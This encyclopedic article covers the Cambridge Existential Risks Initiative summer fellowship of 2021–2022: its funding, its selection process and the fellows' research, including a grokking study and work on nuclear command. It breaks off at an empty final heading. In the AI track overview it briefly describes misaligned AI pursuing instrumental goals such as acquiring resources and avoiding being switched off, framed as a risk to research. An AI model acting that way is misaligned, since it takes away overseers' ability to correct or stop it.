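# The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative Summer Research Fellowship, 2021–2022

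## Founding, the 2021 cohort and funding

The CERI Summer Research Fellowship was a paid programme for students and early-career researchers who wanted to work on threats to humanity's survival. The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI), a project at the University of Cambridge, ran it in the summers of 2021 and 2022. Each fellow researched a danger such as advanced artificial intelligence (AI), pandemics, nuclear war or extreme climate change, and was mentored by a more experienced researcher. Ten fellows took part in 2021 and 24 in 2022. In December 2022 the organisers spun the fellowship off as a separate nonprofit project, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), which still runs it. Far fewer documents survive from 2021 than from 2022, and most of the available information about the first year comes from a grant report, two university news items and a few forum posts.

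An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's future potential. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) quotes two standard definitions, both by philosophers. Nick Bostrom wrote in 2002 of outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and Toby Ord wrote in 2020 of threats to "humanity's longterm potential". Besides extinction, both definitions cover a permanent dystopia and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

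Ord sorts the sources of existential risk into natural hazards, nuclear weapons, biological risks, environmental damage, unaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with human ones) and unknown future risks. He estimates a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the coming century. The argument for working on these risks also holds at lower odds, because even a small cut in a small probability is worth a great deal if humanity's whole future would be lost. CERI's founder, Nandini Shiralkar, made the same case in Trinity College Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme*, saying that a small chance of losing everyone is significant enough that somebody should work on it.

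The fellowship's organisers and funders largely came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members think reducing existential risk is one of those ways. In a forum comment, apparently about CERI, Shiralkar wrote that the aim in practice had been closer to focusing on one area that many people in EA care about, not ideological independence from EA.

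### The setting

Cambridge was a natural place for the fellowship. The university had housed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which the astronomer Martin Rees co-founded, since 2012. According to CSER's *About us*, the centre studies extreme risks from new technologies and human activity, and works to reduce the chance of extinction or civilisational collapse. The city also had an effective altruism group, EA Cambridge, which ran seminar programmes on biosecurity and the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. EA Cambridge was the formal recipient of the fellowship's first grant.

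Similar student programmes were appearing elsewhere. Switzerland had CHERI, and Stanford University had the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which ran an undergraduate fellowship in the summer of 2021. The projects in SERI's *Summer 2021 Undergraduate Research Fellowship* show the range such a programme could cover. One student modelled an outbreak of a bird flu that spreads between people, another worked out balanced diets for a world with suddenly reduced sunlight, and another studied treaties that might slow a technology race.

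An undergraduate started CERI, whereas SERI had faculty behind it from early on. Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards, who taught the Stanford course "Preventing Human Extinction", were planning SERI's fellowships and other activities, according to a funder's note, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, on a two-year grant of $1.5 million.

### The founder and the team

Shiralkar founded CERI in April 2021, during her first year as an engineering student at Trinity College, Cambridge. The pandemic had sent students home, and according to the college, lockdown gave her time to think and plan. She started the organisation in her bedroom, according to *Nandini Shiralkar*, a University of Cambridge Department of Engineering article marking the Vice-Chancellor's Social Impact Award she won for founding it. The first fellows began work that July.

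When Shiralkar founded CERI, she wrote a strategy document setting out its top-level goal and the ways the project might do harm. The team continued to use it in strategy meetings. She advised anyone starting a similar group to spend at least 5% of their time on such questions.

According to *Announcing ERA*, the Existential Risk Alliance's December 2022 post about the spin-off, a mixture of students and full-time community builders (people whose job is to recruit and support others in a movement) ran the fellowship. Students alone ran some of CERI's other projects, such as an online introductory course on existential risks.

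CERI grew from 6 people to 12 between the two summers, according to Shiralkar, though these figures cover the whole organisation and not just the fellowship. In 2022, Will Aldred wrote public posts on the team's behalf, including *Miscellaneous & Meta X-Risk Overview* (Aldred, 2022), which introduced a track for projects that fitted none of the main risk areas. Hannah Erlebach, Lin Bowker-Lonnecker and Shiralkar organised that year's closing symposium. Erlebach seems to have done the largest share, judging by the thanks in *CERI Research Symposium Presentations (incl. Youtube links)* (Aldred, 2022).

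### The summer of 2021

The first fellowship lasted eight weeks. Its ten fellows came from seven countries and worked on pandemics, climate change, nuclear security and AI. Each fellow had a CERI mentor. The four areas roughly follow Ord's list but leave out natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

The programme was virtual, although only the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering states this outright. Trinity's article describes Shiralkar "welcoming" the students, which could have happened online or in person. The rest of the evidence fits a virtual programme. CERI prominently advertised the 2022 fellowship as "in-person", and the 2021 budget of about $5,000 per fellow would hardly have covered two months of housing in Cambridge on top of pay.

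The 2021 programme included a symposium, and Aldred points to recordings of its talks on CERI's YouTube channel. There seems to be no public list of the 2021 fellows, their mentors or their projects. The figure of ten fellows has only a little independent support. In *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum Sequence*, Shiralkar, posting as nandini (2023), gave a running total of over 60 fellows by the end of summer 2023. This is consistent with ten in 2021, 24 in 2022 and the 31 whom Trinity College Cambridge counted in 2023, which make 65.

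Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, gave the warmest assessment of the 2021 programme. He told Trinity College Cambridge that the summer had been a great success and that the calibre of the fellows and the quality of their projects had impressed him deeply. He knew the field well, so his opinion of the research carries some weight, but he was speaking for a centre that had supported CERI, in an article celebrating an award to CERI's founder.

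Shiralkar wrote that after reviewing the first summer, the organisers developed "a completely different model" for the second. She didn't list the changes in that comment, but the visible ones are the move to Cambridge, two extra weeks, more than twice as many fellows and ten times the budget.

### Who paid, and for what

The fellowship's first funding came from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to projects that support the effective altruism movement. The fund gave EA Cambridge $50,450 to pay the ten fellows. *May-August 2021*, the fund's public grant report (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021), listed the fellowship among three highlights from a round of 42 grants worth $1.7 million.

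The fund managers drew on their impressions of similar programmes run in earlier years by the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. They thought a summer fellowship could be a great way for people to catch up with EA thinking and test whether research suited them. CERI had no record of its own for them to judge, since it was a few months old at most. The bar was not especially high either, as the fund accepted 71% of the applications it fully considered, a rate the managers themselves thought looked high at first glance.

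Buck Shlegeris, the fund manager who evaluated the application, added a short comment after the summer saying he thought the programme had gone well, based on survey data and his rough sense of the fellows. The report doesn't include the survey. His opinion is informed and useful, but he had helped to fund the programme, and his comment falls far short of an evaluation.

Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, took over for 2022. The foundation recommended a grant of $509,543 for a Cambridge summer programme for students to research existential risk reduction. It had invited applications from outreach projects to enlarge the community of people who want to improve the long-term future. In a record of its later support for ERA, Open Philanthropy dates this first grant to March 2022.

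Both funders were therefore supporting the fellowship mainly for its people, and neither gave a possible research result as a reason. CERI was less consistent about its own priorities. In its call for applicants, it wrote that very successful projects would slightly reduce the likelihood of extinction, permanent collapse or a permanent loss of potential, and it called the fellows' own learning and skills "a secondary goal". By September 2022 Aldred had reversed that order, explaining that CERI's theory of change had more to do with training fellows for more useful careers than with the direct impact of that summer's research. His version is closer to the funders' stated reasons, and is probably a fairer standard for ten weeks' work by people new to a field.

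### A disputed figure

Sources differ on the size of the 2022 grant. According to the topic page *Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, CERI had received nearly $750,000 from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, almost 50% more than Open Philanthropy's own figure.

The higher number was probably converted from pounds. Trinity College and the Department of Engineering both reported a grant of £550,000, and Shiralkar used the same figure when she spoke to the department. CERI's call for applicants listed a £5,600 stipend as about $7,400. At that rate, £550,000 is about $727,000, which an editor could fairly round to "nearly $750,000".

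That may explain where the forum's figure came from, but not why Open Philanthropy lists so much less. The exchange rate can't account for the difference, because £550,000 would equal $509,543 only if the pound were worth about 93 US cents, lower than it has ever traded. The Effective Altruism Forum's edit history shows that the editor who entered the higher figure cited Open Philanthropy's grants database. The database may therefore have shown a larger sum in mid-2022, which the foundation later reduced, perhaps because CERI didn't need all of it. Open Philanthropy does revise its entries (it updated the amount of a later ERA grant in April 2025), but nothing confirms that it revised this one. Open Philanthropy's figure is the better one to use because it comes from the funder and is more recent.

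Half a million dollars was in line with what Open Philanthropy was paying elsewhere. Its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2022) records a $400,000 grant in June 2022 for SERI's summer fellowships, made through a Berkeley nonprofit that worked with the Stanford group. Open Philanthropy separately gave the same nonprofit $210,000 for SERI fellows' stipends.

### Cost per fellow

Dividing each grant by the number of fellows makes the second summer look about four times as expensive as the first.

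| | 2021 | 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Funder | EA Infrastructure Fund | Open Philanthropy |
| Grant | $50,450 | $509,543 |
| Fellows | 10 | 24 |
| Length | 8 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Format | Virtual | In person |
| Grant per fellow | about $5,000 | about $21,000 |
| Grant per fellow per week | about $630 | about $2,100 |

Higher pay accounts for little of the difference. The 2022 stipend was about $7,400, or $740 a week. If the whole 2021 grant went to the fellows, as the fund's description suggests, they received about $630 a week. Twenty-four stipends in 2022 come to roughly $178,000, about a third of the Open Philanthropy grant.

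Mentors' pay took up at most a small share of the grant. The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative offered £40 an hour on its form for prospective mentors, so an hour a week for each fellow would have cost less than £10,000 over the summer. That leaves around $320,000, or $13,000 per fellow, for college rooms, food, travel, an office, events and whatever the grant contributed to staff. Most of the extra money therefore went on bringing people to Cambridge and running a programme for them there. If the grant was actually £550,000, the amount per fellow rises to about $30,000 and the stipends' share falls to a quarter.

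These figures are all grant amounts, not audited costs. CERI may have spent less in 2022 than it received, and the 2021 grant may not have covered all of that year's costs. The fund described the 2021 grant as pay for ten fellows, so any pay for mentors or organisers that summer would have had to come from elsewhere, and some of them may have worked for free.

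## How fellows were selected, supported and mentored in 2022

CERI ran the 2022 fellowship mainly to train people who might then choose careers in existential risk, and producing papers was a secondary aim. Aldred gave the fullest account of the reasoning in *Nuclear Risk Overview*, which described two ways a summer of research might reduce risk. Fellows' findings would help grant-makers and policymakers decide how much to spend on nuclear risk and which measures to back. The larger but less direct benefit would come from fellows gaining skills and meeting senior researchers, which would leave more people able to do good research on nuclear weapons and AI in later years. He wrote this in March 2022, so at least one organiser was putting training first before any fellow arrived.

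The larger path depends on what the fellows would have done otherwise. Aldred thought that someone who wanted to research AI governance (the laws, institutions and industry practices that shape how AI is built and used) but couldn't get a summer post would probably take an unrelated internship and read about AI governance in their spare time. He was 80% confident that at least 20 people would do this for every one who found a grant to research alone. If he was right, ten weeks of supervised research was a big change for most fellows. But CERI also selected for motivation, and some of the most motivated applicants would presumably have got into the field without the fellowship.

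### The five tracks

CERI divided the fellowship into five tracks: AI, biosecurity, nuclear risk, extreme climate change, and "miscellaneous and meta". It hoped to take 20 to 30 fellows in all and expected about ten to work on AI.

CERI's case for the AI track was that machines might become more intelligent than people. Such machines could transform economies and balances of power, and humans might no longer make the main decisions about the future. CERI argued that keeping control would probably take a lot of work in advance, and that too few researchers were identifying what could go wrong and turning those risks into questions that someone could work on.

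The technical side of the track dealt with alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. CERI named two ways this could fail. Developers might communicate their intentions badly, so that the system pursues what they specified instead of what they wanted. A system might also develop instrumental goals, which help it achieve almost any other goal. The usual examples are acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. CERI also invited work on how to control a misaligned system or intervene in what it does.

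In AI governance, CERI was concerned first with the conditions under which people build advanced AI. Economic and political pressures affect developers' ability and willingness to align a system. For instance, a company racing a rival has less time for safety work. CERI was also concerned with what happens after advanced AI is built, since malicious or misguided people could misuse even a well-aligned system, and advanced AI could interact badly with other dangerous technologies.

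These are research areas rather than specific projects. CERI pointed applicants to two introductory overviews and to the curricula of AGI Safety Fundamentals, EA Cambridge's seminar programme, but mostly left them to find their own questions. This probably suited newcomers less well than people who already knew the field.

The nuclear track gave applicants more to start from, including a list of research ideas with advice on how to begin many of them. Aldred invited projects modelling particular wars, such as one between India and Pakistan, or studying uncertainties common to many scenarios, such as how the number of people who starve depends on the fall in crop yields. He also wanted fellows to find and compare ways of reducing the risk.

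He also argued that the nuclear track could be good preparation for a career in AI governance, though he expected this to be controversial. AI governance was so new that junior researchers struggled to get in or to do anything directly useful. By his count, only about 12 full-time equivalents in the existential risk community worked on nuclear risk, so a beginner there had a better chance of finding something both new and relevant to a real decision. They would also learn about geopolitics and policy, and find out whether research suited them. They would miss out on specialist knowledge of AI and contacts in the field, which CERI planned to partly make up for by letting nuclear fellows take the AI governance seminars.

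The argument is reasonable but narrower than it looks. Aldred was mostly comparing nuclear research with doing no existential risk research at all, and almost any serious project would be better than that. He was less sure that a nuclear project would beat an AI governance project for someone who could choose either, and he acknowledged in a footnote that cybersecurity or near-term AI policy might be better training.

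CERI invited climate projects on warming of 5°C or more, on unlikely catastrophes at the 2–3°C of warming then expected by 2100, and on climate change as a driver of other dangers, such as war between nuclear powers over water. It thought the third topic was the most promising, partly because studies of the direct effects of warming tend to leave out how people respond.

For the miscellaneous track, Aldred suggested topics including space governance, forecasting, the history of social movements, and how to prioritize among the risks.

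CERI's collection of posts about the 2022 programme includes an overview of every track except biosecurity. On a later page, ERA favours policy projects and warns that research on dangerous pathogens can itself spread dangerous information. The 2022 track probably worked in much the same way. One of its projects, described in CSER's *CERI Fellows 2022* (2022), assessed whether existing guidance on screening synthetic DNA orders was technically feasible, and led to a policy briefing.

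### Getting in

CERI advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum, in the movement's Slack groups, and on LinkedIn and Facebook, where it spent about £500. Anyone could apply, but CERI particularly encouraged undergraduates. The deadline was 3 April.

The main test was a written application with essay-style questions, meant to take about two hours. Two people, one of them the track lead, assessed each application without knowing whose it was, and the best applicants went on to a short interview. The assessors looked for the ability to contribute to existential risk research and the motivation to reduce the risks.

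CERI received about 650 applications for 24 places, an acceptance rate of roughly 3.7%. That summer, SERI accepted about 10% of its applicants and CHERI about 26%. Somewhat fewer than 650 people may have applied to CERI, since a year later ERA received 631 applications from 556 people, some of whom had applied to several tracks. According to the Existential Risk Alliance, more than 60% of the 2022 fellows were undergraduates, or at least 15 of the 24. CERI was therefore very selective among people with short research records, and it had to rely heavily on what they wrote.

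### The argument over the application form

In December 2022 a forum user, Rina, who remembered the applications taking a long time, asked whether the next one could start with a shorter set of questions. Rina was mainly concerned about the weakest applicants, who had little chance and, as far as Rina knew, got no feedback. If the bottom fifth of the 650 applicants spent an hour each, they spent 130 hours in total, and a 20-minute form would have saved about 87. Rina also thought it was a real loss that people who narrowly missed a place got no explanation.

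Moritz von Knebel, a successful applicant, replied that writing the proposal had been useful in itself. It had made a vague idea more definite, and von Knebel had spent quite a few hours reading research agendas to check that the project filled a gap. Von Knebel thought this time would have been well spent even after a rejection, but admitted to a possible bias. Shiralkar said the team had considered a shorter form but had chosen one that would help applicants explore the field. Several applicants had told CERI that they learnt something from it.

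Rina's estimate is low because it leaves out four-fifths of the applicants and assumes only an hour each. At two hours each, the 650 applications would have taken about 1,300 hours, or 54 hours per place awarded. The fellowship involved about 9,600 hours of work, if all 24 fellows worked 40 hours a week for ten weeks. On these assumptions, the applications took about 14% as much time as the fellowship.

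Two hours may be an underestimate too. ERA asked the next year's applicants to spend no more than two hours on a similar form. In *Hiring Retrospective*, Oscar Delaney (OscarD, 2023), a 2022 fellow who had since joined ERA's staff, reported that 17 successful applicants said they had spent 6.8 hours on average, with a range from one hour to 20. Delaney called the two-hour limit unrealistic and a mistake. At that average, CERI's 650 applications would have taken about 4,400 hours. That is probably too high, since successful applicants are likely to have worked harder on their forms than the rest, but a true figure of 2,000 or 3,000 hours wouldn't be surprising.

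Nobody seems to have asked rejected applicants what they got out of those hours, so it is unclear whether the time was wasted. Von Knebel got in, and Shiralkar was passing on comments from an unknown number of people who chose to make them. All 17 respondents to the 2023 survey had also won places; nine found the form slightly too long and eight found it about right. Von Knebel spotted a weakness in Rina's argument. Most applicants were students, and they may not have given up much by spending an evening on an application.

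A shorter first stage would probably have been better, and it could have kept the benefits Shiralkar described. If everyone had answered 20 minutes of questions and the best 200 had then written a two-hour proposal, applicants would have spent about 620 hours in total, less than half of 1,300. People with a real research idea would still have had a reason to work it out. The main risk is that a quick filter would have rejected some good candidates, particularly undergraduates, whom CERI especially wanted but who have little to show on a short form.

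Giving rejected applicants feedback is harder. Von Knebel guessed that individual comments would take one person a few hundred hours, which seems about right, since 20 minutes for each rejected application comes to just over 200 hours. Giving feedback only on request takes much less time. ERA did this in 2023 and answered 19 of the 23 people who asked, though Delaney recalled that staff had told only rejected interviewees that they could ask.

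Long application forms were normal for this kind of programme. SERI expected its 2022 application to take one to four hours. Delaney wanted to shorten ERA's form only slightly, because most of the questions had worked well for identifying the best candidates. According to ERA's *About the Fellowship*, the first stage for winter 2027 should still take about two hours.

### Ten weeks in Cambridge

The fellowship ran from 4 July to 9 September 2022. Fellows received a £5,600 stipend, or £14 an hour for a 40-hour week, plus free accommodation, food and travel. They lived at Emmanuel College and worked together in an office in central Cambridge.

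This made the fellowship practical for students who couldn't otherwise afford a summer in Cambridge. It also put nearly all the fellows in one place, which mattered for a programme meant to build lasting professional contacts. CERI hoped the AI fellows would share ideas and talk through one another's coding errors in the office. It planned talks and question sessions with experts, and trips to Oxford and London, where many organisations working on existential risk were based.

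Fellows could work alone or in groups, and those who hadn't yet taken EA Cambridge's seminar programme on their subject could join it. For the nuclear track, Aldred had to build the programme himself, and in March he was still trying to have it ready by summer.

The organisers commented on drafts as well. Aldred, who co-led the fellowship, told fellows to state a conclusion even when they weren't confident of it, to put numbers on words like "likely", and to contact the grant-maker they hoped to influence early on. He thought most junior researchers read for too long before they started writing. Most projects were meant to produce a forum post or a document for a decision-maker in effective altruism, so academic polish mattered less than in a master's thesis.

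### Mentors

Each fellow was also supposed to have weekly guidance from a researcher in the field. CERI recruited mentors through its own contacts and an open form, on which it offered £40 an hour. It would send people who signed up a list of fellows with similar interests, and they could then say whether they wanted to mentor any of them. Several researchers and affiliates of CSER became mentors.

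The track leads matched fellows with mentors before the programme began. They considered what each fellow wanted to research and what kind of mentoring would help that person most in the long run. In four of the tracks, they already had a pool of mentors while they were assessing applications. Miscellaneous projects were too varied for that, so Aldred told applicants to name one or more possible mentors, whom CERI would then contact.

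This could have put undergraduates with no contacts at a disadvantage and may have discouraged some from applying. Those who were accepted don't seem to have lacked help. All three miscellaneous projects in Aldred's list of symposium talks had at least two mentors, while most projects in the other tracks had one. There is no similar record of how often fellows and mentors met, so it is unclear whether they met weekly as planned.

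### The symposium

On 5 September, the Monday of the last week, the fellows presented their research at a symposium. Aldred lists 19 talks by 21 of the 24 fellows, and CERI put most of the recordings on YouTube. The presentations gave fellows practice in explaining their work and something public to show future employers.

Five of the 19 talks never went online. Aldred gave the reason as "infohazards or other reasons". An infohazard is true information that could cause harm if it spread, such as a method for making a pathogen more dangerous. He didn't say which talks were missing because of infohazards. Two of the five were about AI, one was about nuclear deterrence, one was about crop pests and one was in the miscellaneous track. All four biosecurity talks went online, even though biosecurity is the field where people worry most about infohazards. The fellows may have chosen safe topics.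 Three of the four talks were about detecting outbreaks or stopping people from making dangerous pathogens, and the fourth was about global health governance.

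## The 2022 fellows and their research

The symposium programme that Aldred posted is the closest thing to a list of the 2022 fellows, and it names 21 of the 24. The other three may have dropped out, or stayed all summer without giving a talk. Aldred's photo caption also names Herbie Bradley and Dewi Erwan, who were not speakers or mentors and are not among the organisers he thanks. They could be two of the missing fellows, but the photo includes organisers, so they may have been staff.

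| Track | Fellow | Project | Mentor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI, technical | Alexander Davies | Surprising generalisation in neural networks | Lauro Langosco |
| | Pranav Gade | Infrastructure considerations for advanced machine learning systems* | Jeffrey Ladish |
| | Tim Farrelly | An "empathy mechanism" for AI agents | Ivana Dusparic, Tim Franzmeyer, Christian Schroeder de Witt |
| AI, governance | Somsubhro Bagchi | Article 15 of the EU AI Act: sharing duties between developers and deployers* | Risto Uuk |
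| | Catherine Brewer | AI and government surveillance | Cecil Abungu |
| | Yilin Huang | Industry-led safety practices and their lessons for AI | Claire Boine |
| Biosecurity | Hamza Tariq Chaudhry | Global health governance of catastrophic biological risks | Catherine Rhodes |
| | Oscar Delaney, Hanna Pálya | DNA synthesis screening | Becky Mackleprang, Lalitha Sundaram |
| | Brianna Gopaul, Ziyue Zeng | Bottlenecks in biosurveillance | Akhil Bansal |
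| | Sam Pritchard | Faster outbreak detection in West Africa | Sophie Rose |
| Nuclear risk | Nathan Barnard | Effects of transformative technologies on nuclear deterrence* | Matthew Gentzel |
| | Vara Raturi | Nuclear risk between India and Pakistan | Rishi Paul |
| | Peter Rautenbach | Machine learning in nuclear command | Haydn Belfield |
| | Sarah Weiler | Overview of the nuclear risk field | Christian Ruhl |
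| Extreme climate change | Gideon Futerman | Solar geoengineering research and catastrophic risk | Goodwin Gibbins, Jesse Reynolds |
| | Kirke Joamets | Risks from super pest outbreaks to the global food system* | Anonymous |
| Miscellaneous and meta | Jim Buhler | Cooperation and conflict between AI systems in non-causal contexts (where neither can affect the other)* | Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein, one anonymous |
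| | Carson Ezell | Space governance | Giuliana Rotola, Anders Sandberg |
| | Moritz von Knebel | Future generations in political decisions | Matt Boyd, Andrew Leigh |

*The talk is not online.

Six of the listed fellows were on the AI track, though CERI had expected about ten. Rautenbach, on the nuclear track, and Buhler, on the miscellaneous track, also worked on AI.

### Why neural networks generalise late

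Davies spoke about surprising ways in which neural networks generalise to examples they didn't see in training. Six months later Davies, Langosco and the Cambridge researcher David Krueger published *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (2023). The paper very probably came out of the fellowship, since the fellow, mentor and subject all match, but its acknowledgements don't mention CERI.

In grokking, a network first gets all its training examples right while doing little better than guessing on the test examples, then gets the test examples right too after much more training. Alethea Power and colleagues first described it in 2022, in small networks learning arithmetic. In double descent, test performance improves, gets worse as the network starts to overfit its training data, and then improves again. Researchers first saw this as they made networks bigger, and later as they trained them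 for longer.

Power and colleagues thought the two were different, because in grokking the improvement comes long after the network has fitted its training data. Davies and colleagues argued that the underlying process is the same. In their account, a network learns several patterns at different speeds. It first learns a rule of thumb that generalises well, then memorises the training data, which generalises badly. Last, it learns a slower pattern that generalises well, and it ends up relying mainly on that pattern.

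They turned this into a simple model. The chance that pattern $i$ classifies a training example correctly at time $t$ follows an S-shaped curve:

$$p_i(t) = \frac{\gamma_i}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i(t - b_i)}}$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is the largest share of examples the pattern can ever get right, $\alpha_i$ is how fast it develops, and $b_i$ is the midpoint of its rise. The network gets a training example right if at least one pattern does, so its training accuracy is

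$$1 - \prod_i \bigl(1 - p_i(t)\bigr)$$

Each pattern also has a score $g_i$, between 0 and 1, for how well it generalises. If several patterns get the same example right, the model averages their scores to work out test accuracy. If one of them is "preferred", the model uses that pattern's score instead of the average.

That exception makes a large difference to test accuracy. Suppose memorisation has a score of 0, the slow pattern has a score of 1, and both now fit every training example. Leaving the rule of thumb aside, averaging would keep test accuracy at 50%, while preferring the slow pattern raises it to 100%. Real networks that grok do reach about 100%. The model matches this only if the network drops its memorised answers in favour of the general rule, which the equations build in but don't explain.

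Davies and colleagues could switch the model between the two phenomena just by changing $\gamma$ for the rule of thumb and the slow pattern. In grokking, the rule of thumb predicts very little correctly and the slow pattern predicts everything correctly. In double descent, the rule of thumb does well from the start and the slow pattern only adds to that.

Davies and colleagues also predicted that if making a network bigger has much the same effect as training it for longer, grokking should appear as networks grow. To test this, they trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on division modulo 97 (arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours). They varied the networks' width and trained them for up to 400,000 steps. Among networks trained for the same time, test error first fell with size, rose sharply around the size at which they could fit the training data, and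 then fell again. They called this the first demonstration of "model-wise grokking".

They also noticed a small bump early in training. The network quickly learns that zero divided by anything is zero, which lifts it above chance, but it then does worse than chance on everything else. Davies and colleagues attribute this to how the task splits answers between training and test examples. Dividing a given non-zero number by each of 1 to 96 gives a different answer every time, so an answer the network memorised for that number in training is never correct for it in the test.

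The experiment is better evidence than the equations, because model-wise grokking might not have appeared, whereas three patterns with four adjustable numbers each could produce many different curves. But the experiment used only one arithmetic task. Weight decay, a common technique that penalises large weights, is hard for the theory to explain. It speeds up grokking, yet earlier studies of double descent had found that it can stop a network from learning slower patterns. Davies and colleagues could only speculate that weight decay hinders memorisation.

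Later work supports a connection between grokking and double descent, though not necessarily this explanation of it. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) compared the effective number of parameters that networks use on training examples and on new ones. In both phenomena, the gap between these numbers widened as test performance kept improving after the network had fitted its training data. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) cites Davies and colleagues and also covers emergent abilities. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) again studies grokking and double descent together.

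The link to safety is indirect. Davies and colleagues wrote that developers may need to be certain a model is safe before they scale it up beyond their ability to control it. It is hard to be certain while nobody can reliably predict how a network will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

Farrelly's project on an "empathy mechanism" was the other technical AI talk that went online. There seems to be no written version.

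### Surveillance and nuclear command

Brewer tried to predict how governments would use AI for surveillance over the next 15 years. According to CSER, the project used case studies of similar technologies and past changes in state surveillance, then drew on existing research to assess the harms and benefits, including the effect on existential risk. Surveillance might reduce that risk by catching someone building a weapon, or increase it by helping a regime stay in power permanently. Brewer also looked at whether technical solutions could ease the usual trade-off between privacy and other values. According to ERA, Brewer also modelled the factors that affect how governments adopt AI surveillance. Neither organisation reported the results. Huang asked what the history of companies setting their own safety standards can teach people who want to govern advanced AI.

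Rautenbach wrote more for the public than most fellows. He published *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* (Rautenbach, 2022) with the Arms Control Association in September. With further grant support, he finished a full report, *Machine Learning and Nuclear Command* (Rautenbach, 2022), that November. He combined research on nuclear deterrence and AI safety to ask what might go wrong if nuclear powers used machine learning to detect attacks and advise leaders.

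He thought they had good reasons to try. Machine learning systems don't get tired, can search huge amounts of sensor data and might reduce false alarms. But their errors can be hard to spot, and operators may trust them too much. In his view, automating more of the analysis means handing over part of the decision in advance. He thought some ways of managing this problem were better than others, but that none would solve it.

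Rautenbach's most interesting claim is that human weakness has helped to prevent accidental nuclear war. His best example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose early-warning system showed five incoming American missiles in 1983. Petrov doubted the system, thought the attack was too small to make sense, and reported a false alarm. The American cases support the claim less well. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip made it look as if 2,200 missiles were coming. National Security Advisor Zbigniew Brzezinski was about to tell President Carter when he learned in a final phone call that it was a mistake. Further checking seems to have mattered more there than anyone's doubts, and a military that adopted machine learning could keep those checks.

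Rautenbach recommended more research funding, training operators to understand the limits of their systems, and new experimental wargames. The wargames may be the most useful. Real command systems are highly classified, so he had to rely on public statements and existing studies. A wargame could at least test whether people defer to a machine under pressure.

### How to think about nuclear risk

Weiler set out to map the whole nuclear risk field. She spent about three weeks cataloguing organisations and how each one expected its work to help, then gave that up and tried drawing a network of possible goals. She finally settled on a list of questions for anyone deciding what to work on. The questions start with how much nuclear risk matters compared with other problems, then ask which outcome to aim for, which strategy to use, and which specific projects to pursue. She identified five broad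 strategies for preventing nuclear war: complete disarmament, stable deterrence, stronger norms against nuclear use, changes to the security environment of nuclear states, and better protection against accidents and theft.

Weiler published the results as a series of forum posts, *Wrapping my head around the nuclear risks cause area*. Her main conclusion was that most people in the field should try to prevent any use of nuclear weapons, rather than concentrate on the largest wars or on surviving them. Effective altruists interested in existential risk often prioritise these instead, because the largest wars seem most likely to end civilisation. Weiler thought that even a single nuclear strike could start a chain of events leading to collapse. She also worried that preparing for nuclear war would make it seem more thinkable.

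Several readers disagreed, and Weiler's replies are on her forum profile. She accepted that the worst wars get less attention, and that there was a sound case for work on food supplies after a nuclear war. Aldred had encouraged fellows to put probabilities on the effects of each approach, but Weiler wouldn't, because she thought nobody had identified all the possible effects. She also admitted that she had disliked the focus on worst cases before she had arguments against it.

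Weiler's point about unknown effects is fair, but it applies to prevention as well as preparation. Her worry about making war thinkable is harder to assess. She said she couldn't really imagine evidence that would substantially change her mind about it, so readers who don't share her intuition have little basis for judging it.

### DNA screening, geoengineering and institutions

Delaney and Pálya studied how companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, which could help someone recreate a dangerous pathogen. They reviewed screening methods in use or under development, and compared checking orders against a list with using machine learning to predict what a sequence would do. CSER said they were preparing an academic review as well as their policy briefing, but didn't report which approach they favoured.

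US policy has changed since then. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* recounts that screening was largely voluntary for decades. The Biden administration then tied federal funding to buying from companies that comply with its screening framework, and a Trump administration order emphasised enforcement and wider coverage. Delaney and Pálya's question of whether the guidance is technically feasible matters more once a company can lose customers for not following it.

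Futerman studied solar radiation modification, proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight away. The fellowship project produced a framework for categorising research on the subject, which Futerman took to a one-day workshop in Utrecht in September 2022. Researchers from 13 institutions attended. *RESILIENCER Workshop Report on Solar Radiation Modification Research and Existential Risk Released* (Deogin, 2023), which Futerman wrote under the username Deogin, calls the event the first workshop on how this research interacts with existential risk.

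The participants disagreed about the technology, but both sides distrusted the new framing. Those more in favour of the technology feared that talk of existential risk would suppress research, while those more worried about it feared that existential risk would become an excuse to ignore their other concerns and develop the technology faster. Futerman also found that people responded better to the idea of worst-case scenarios than to the term "existential risk".

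Futerman and SJ Beard hosted a second workshop at CSER in March 2023. Some participants had first imagined, in an exercise, how the technology and its governance might develop between 2030 and 2050, according to CSER's *Workshop Report* (2023). The project therefore continued well beyond the summer and reached specialists outside effective altruism. Few of the other projects can be shown to have done the same.

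The two remaining miscellaneous talks were about institutions. Ezell analysed how countries currently govern space and how to design institutions that adapt better and take the long-term future into account. Von Knebel compared good and bad examples of how political systems consider future generations, looking for ways to overcome short-term thinking.

### Later careers

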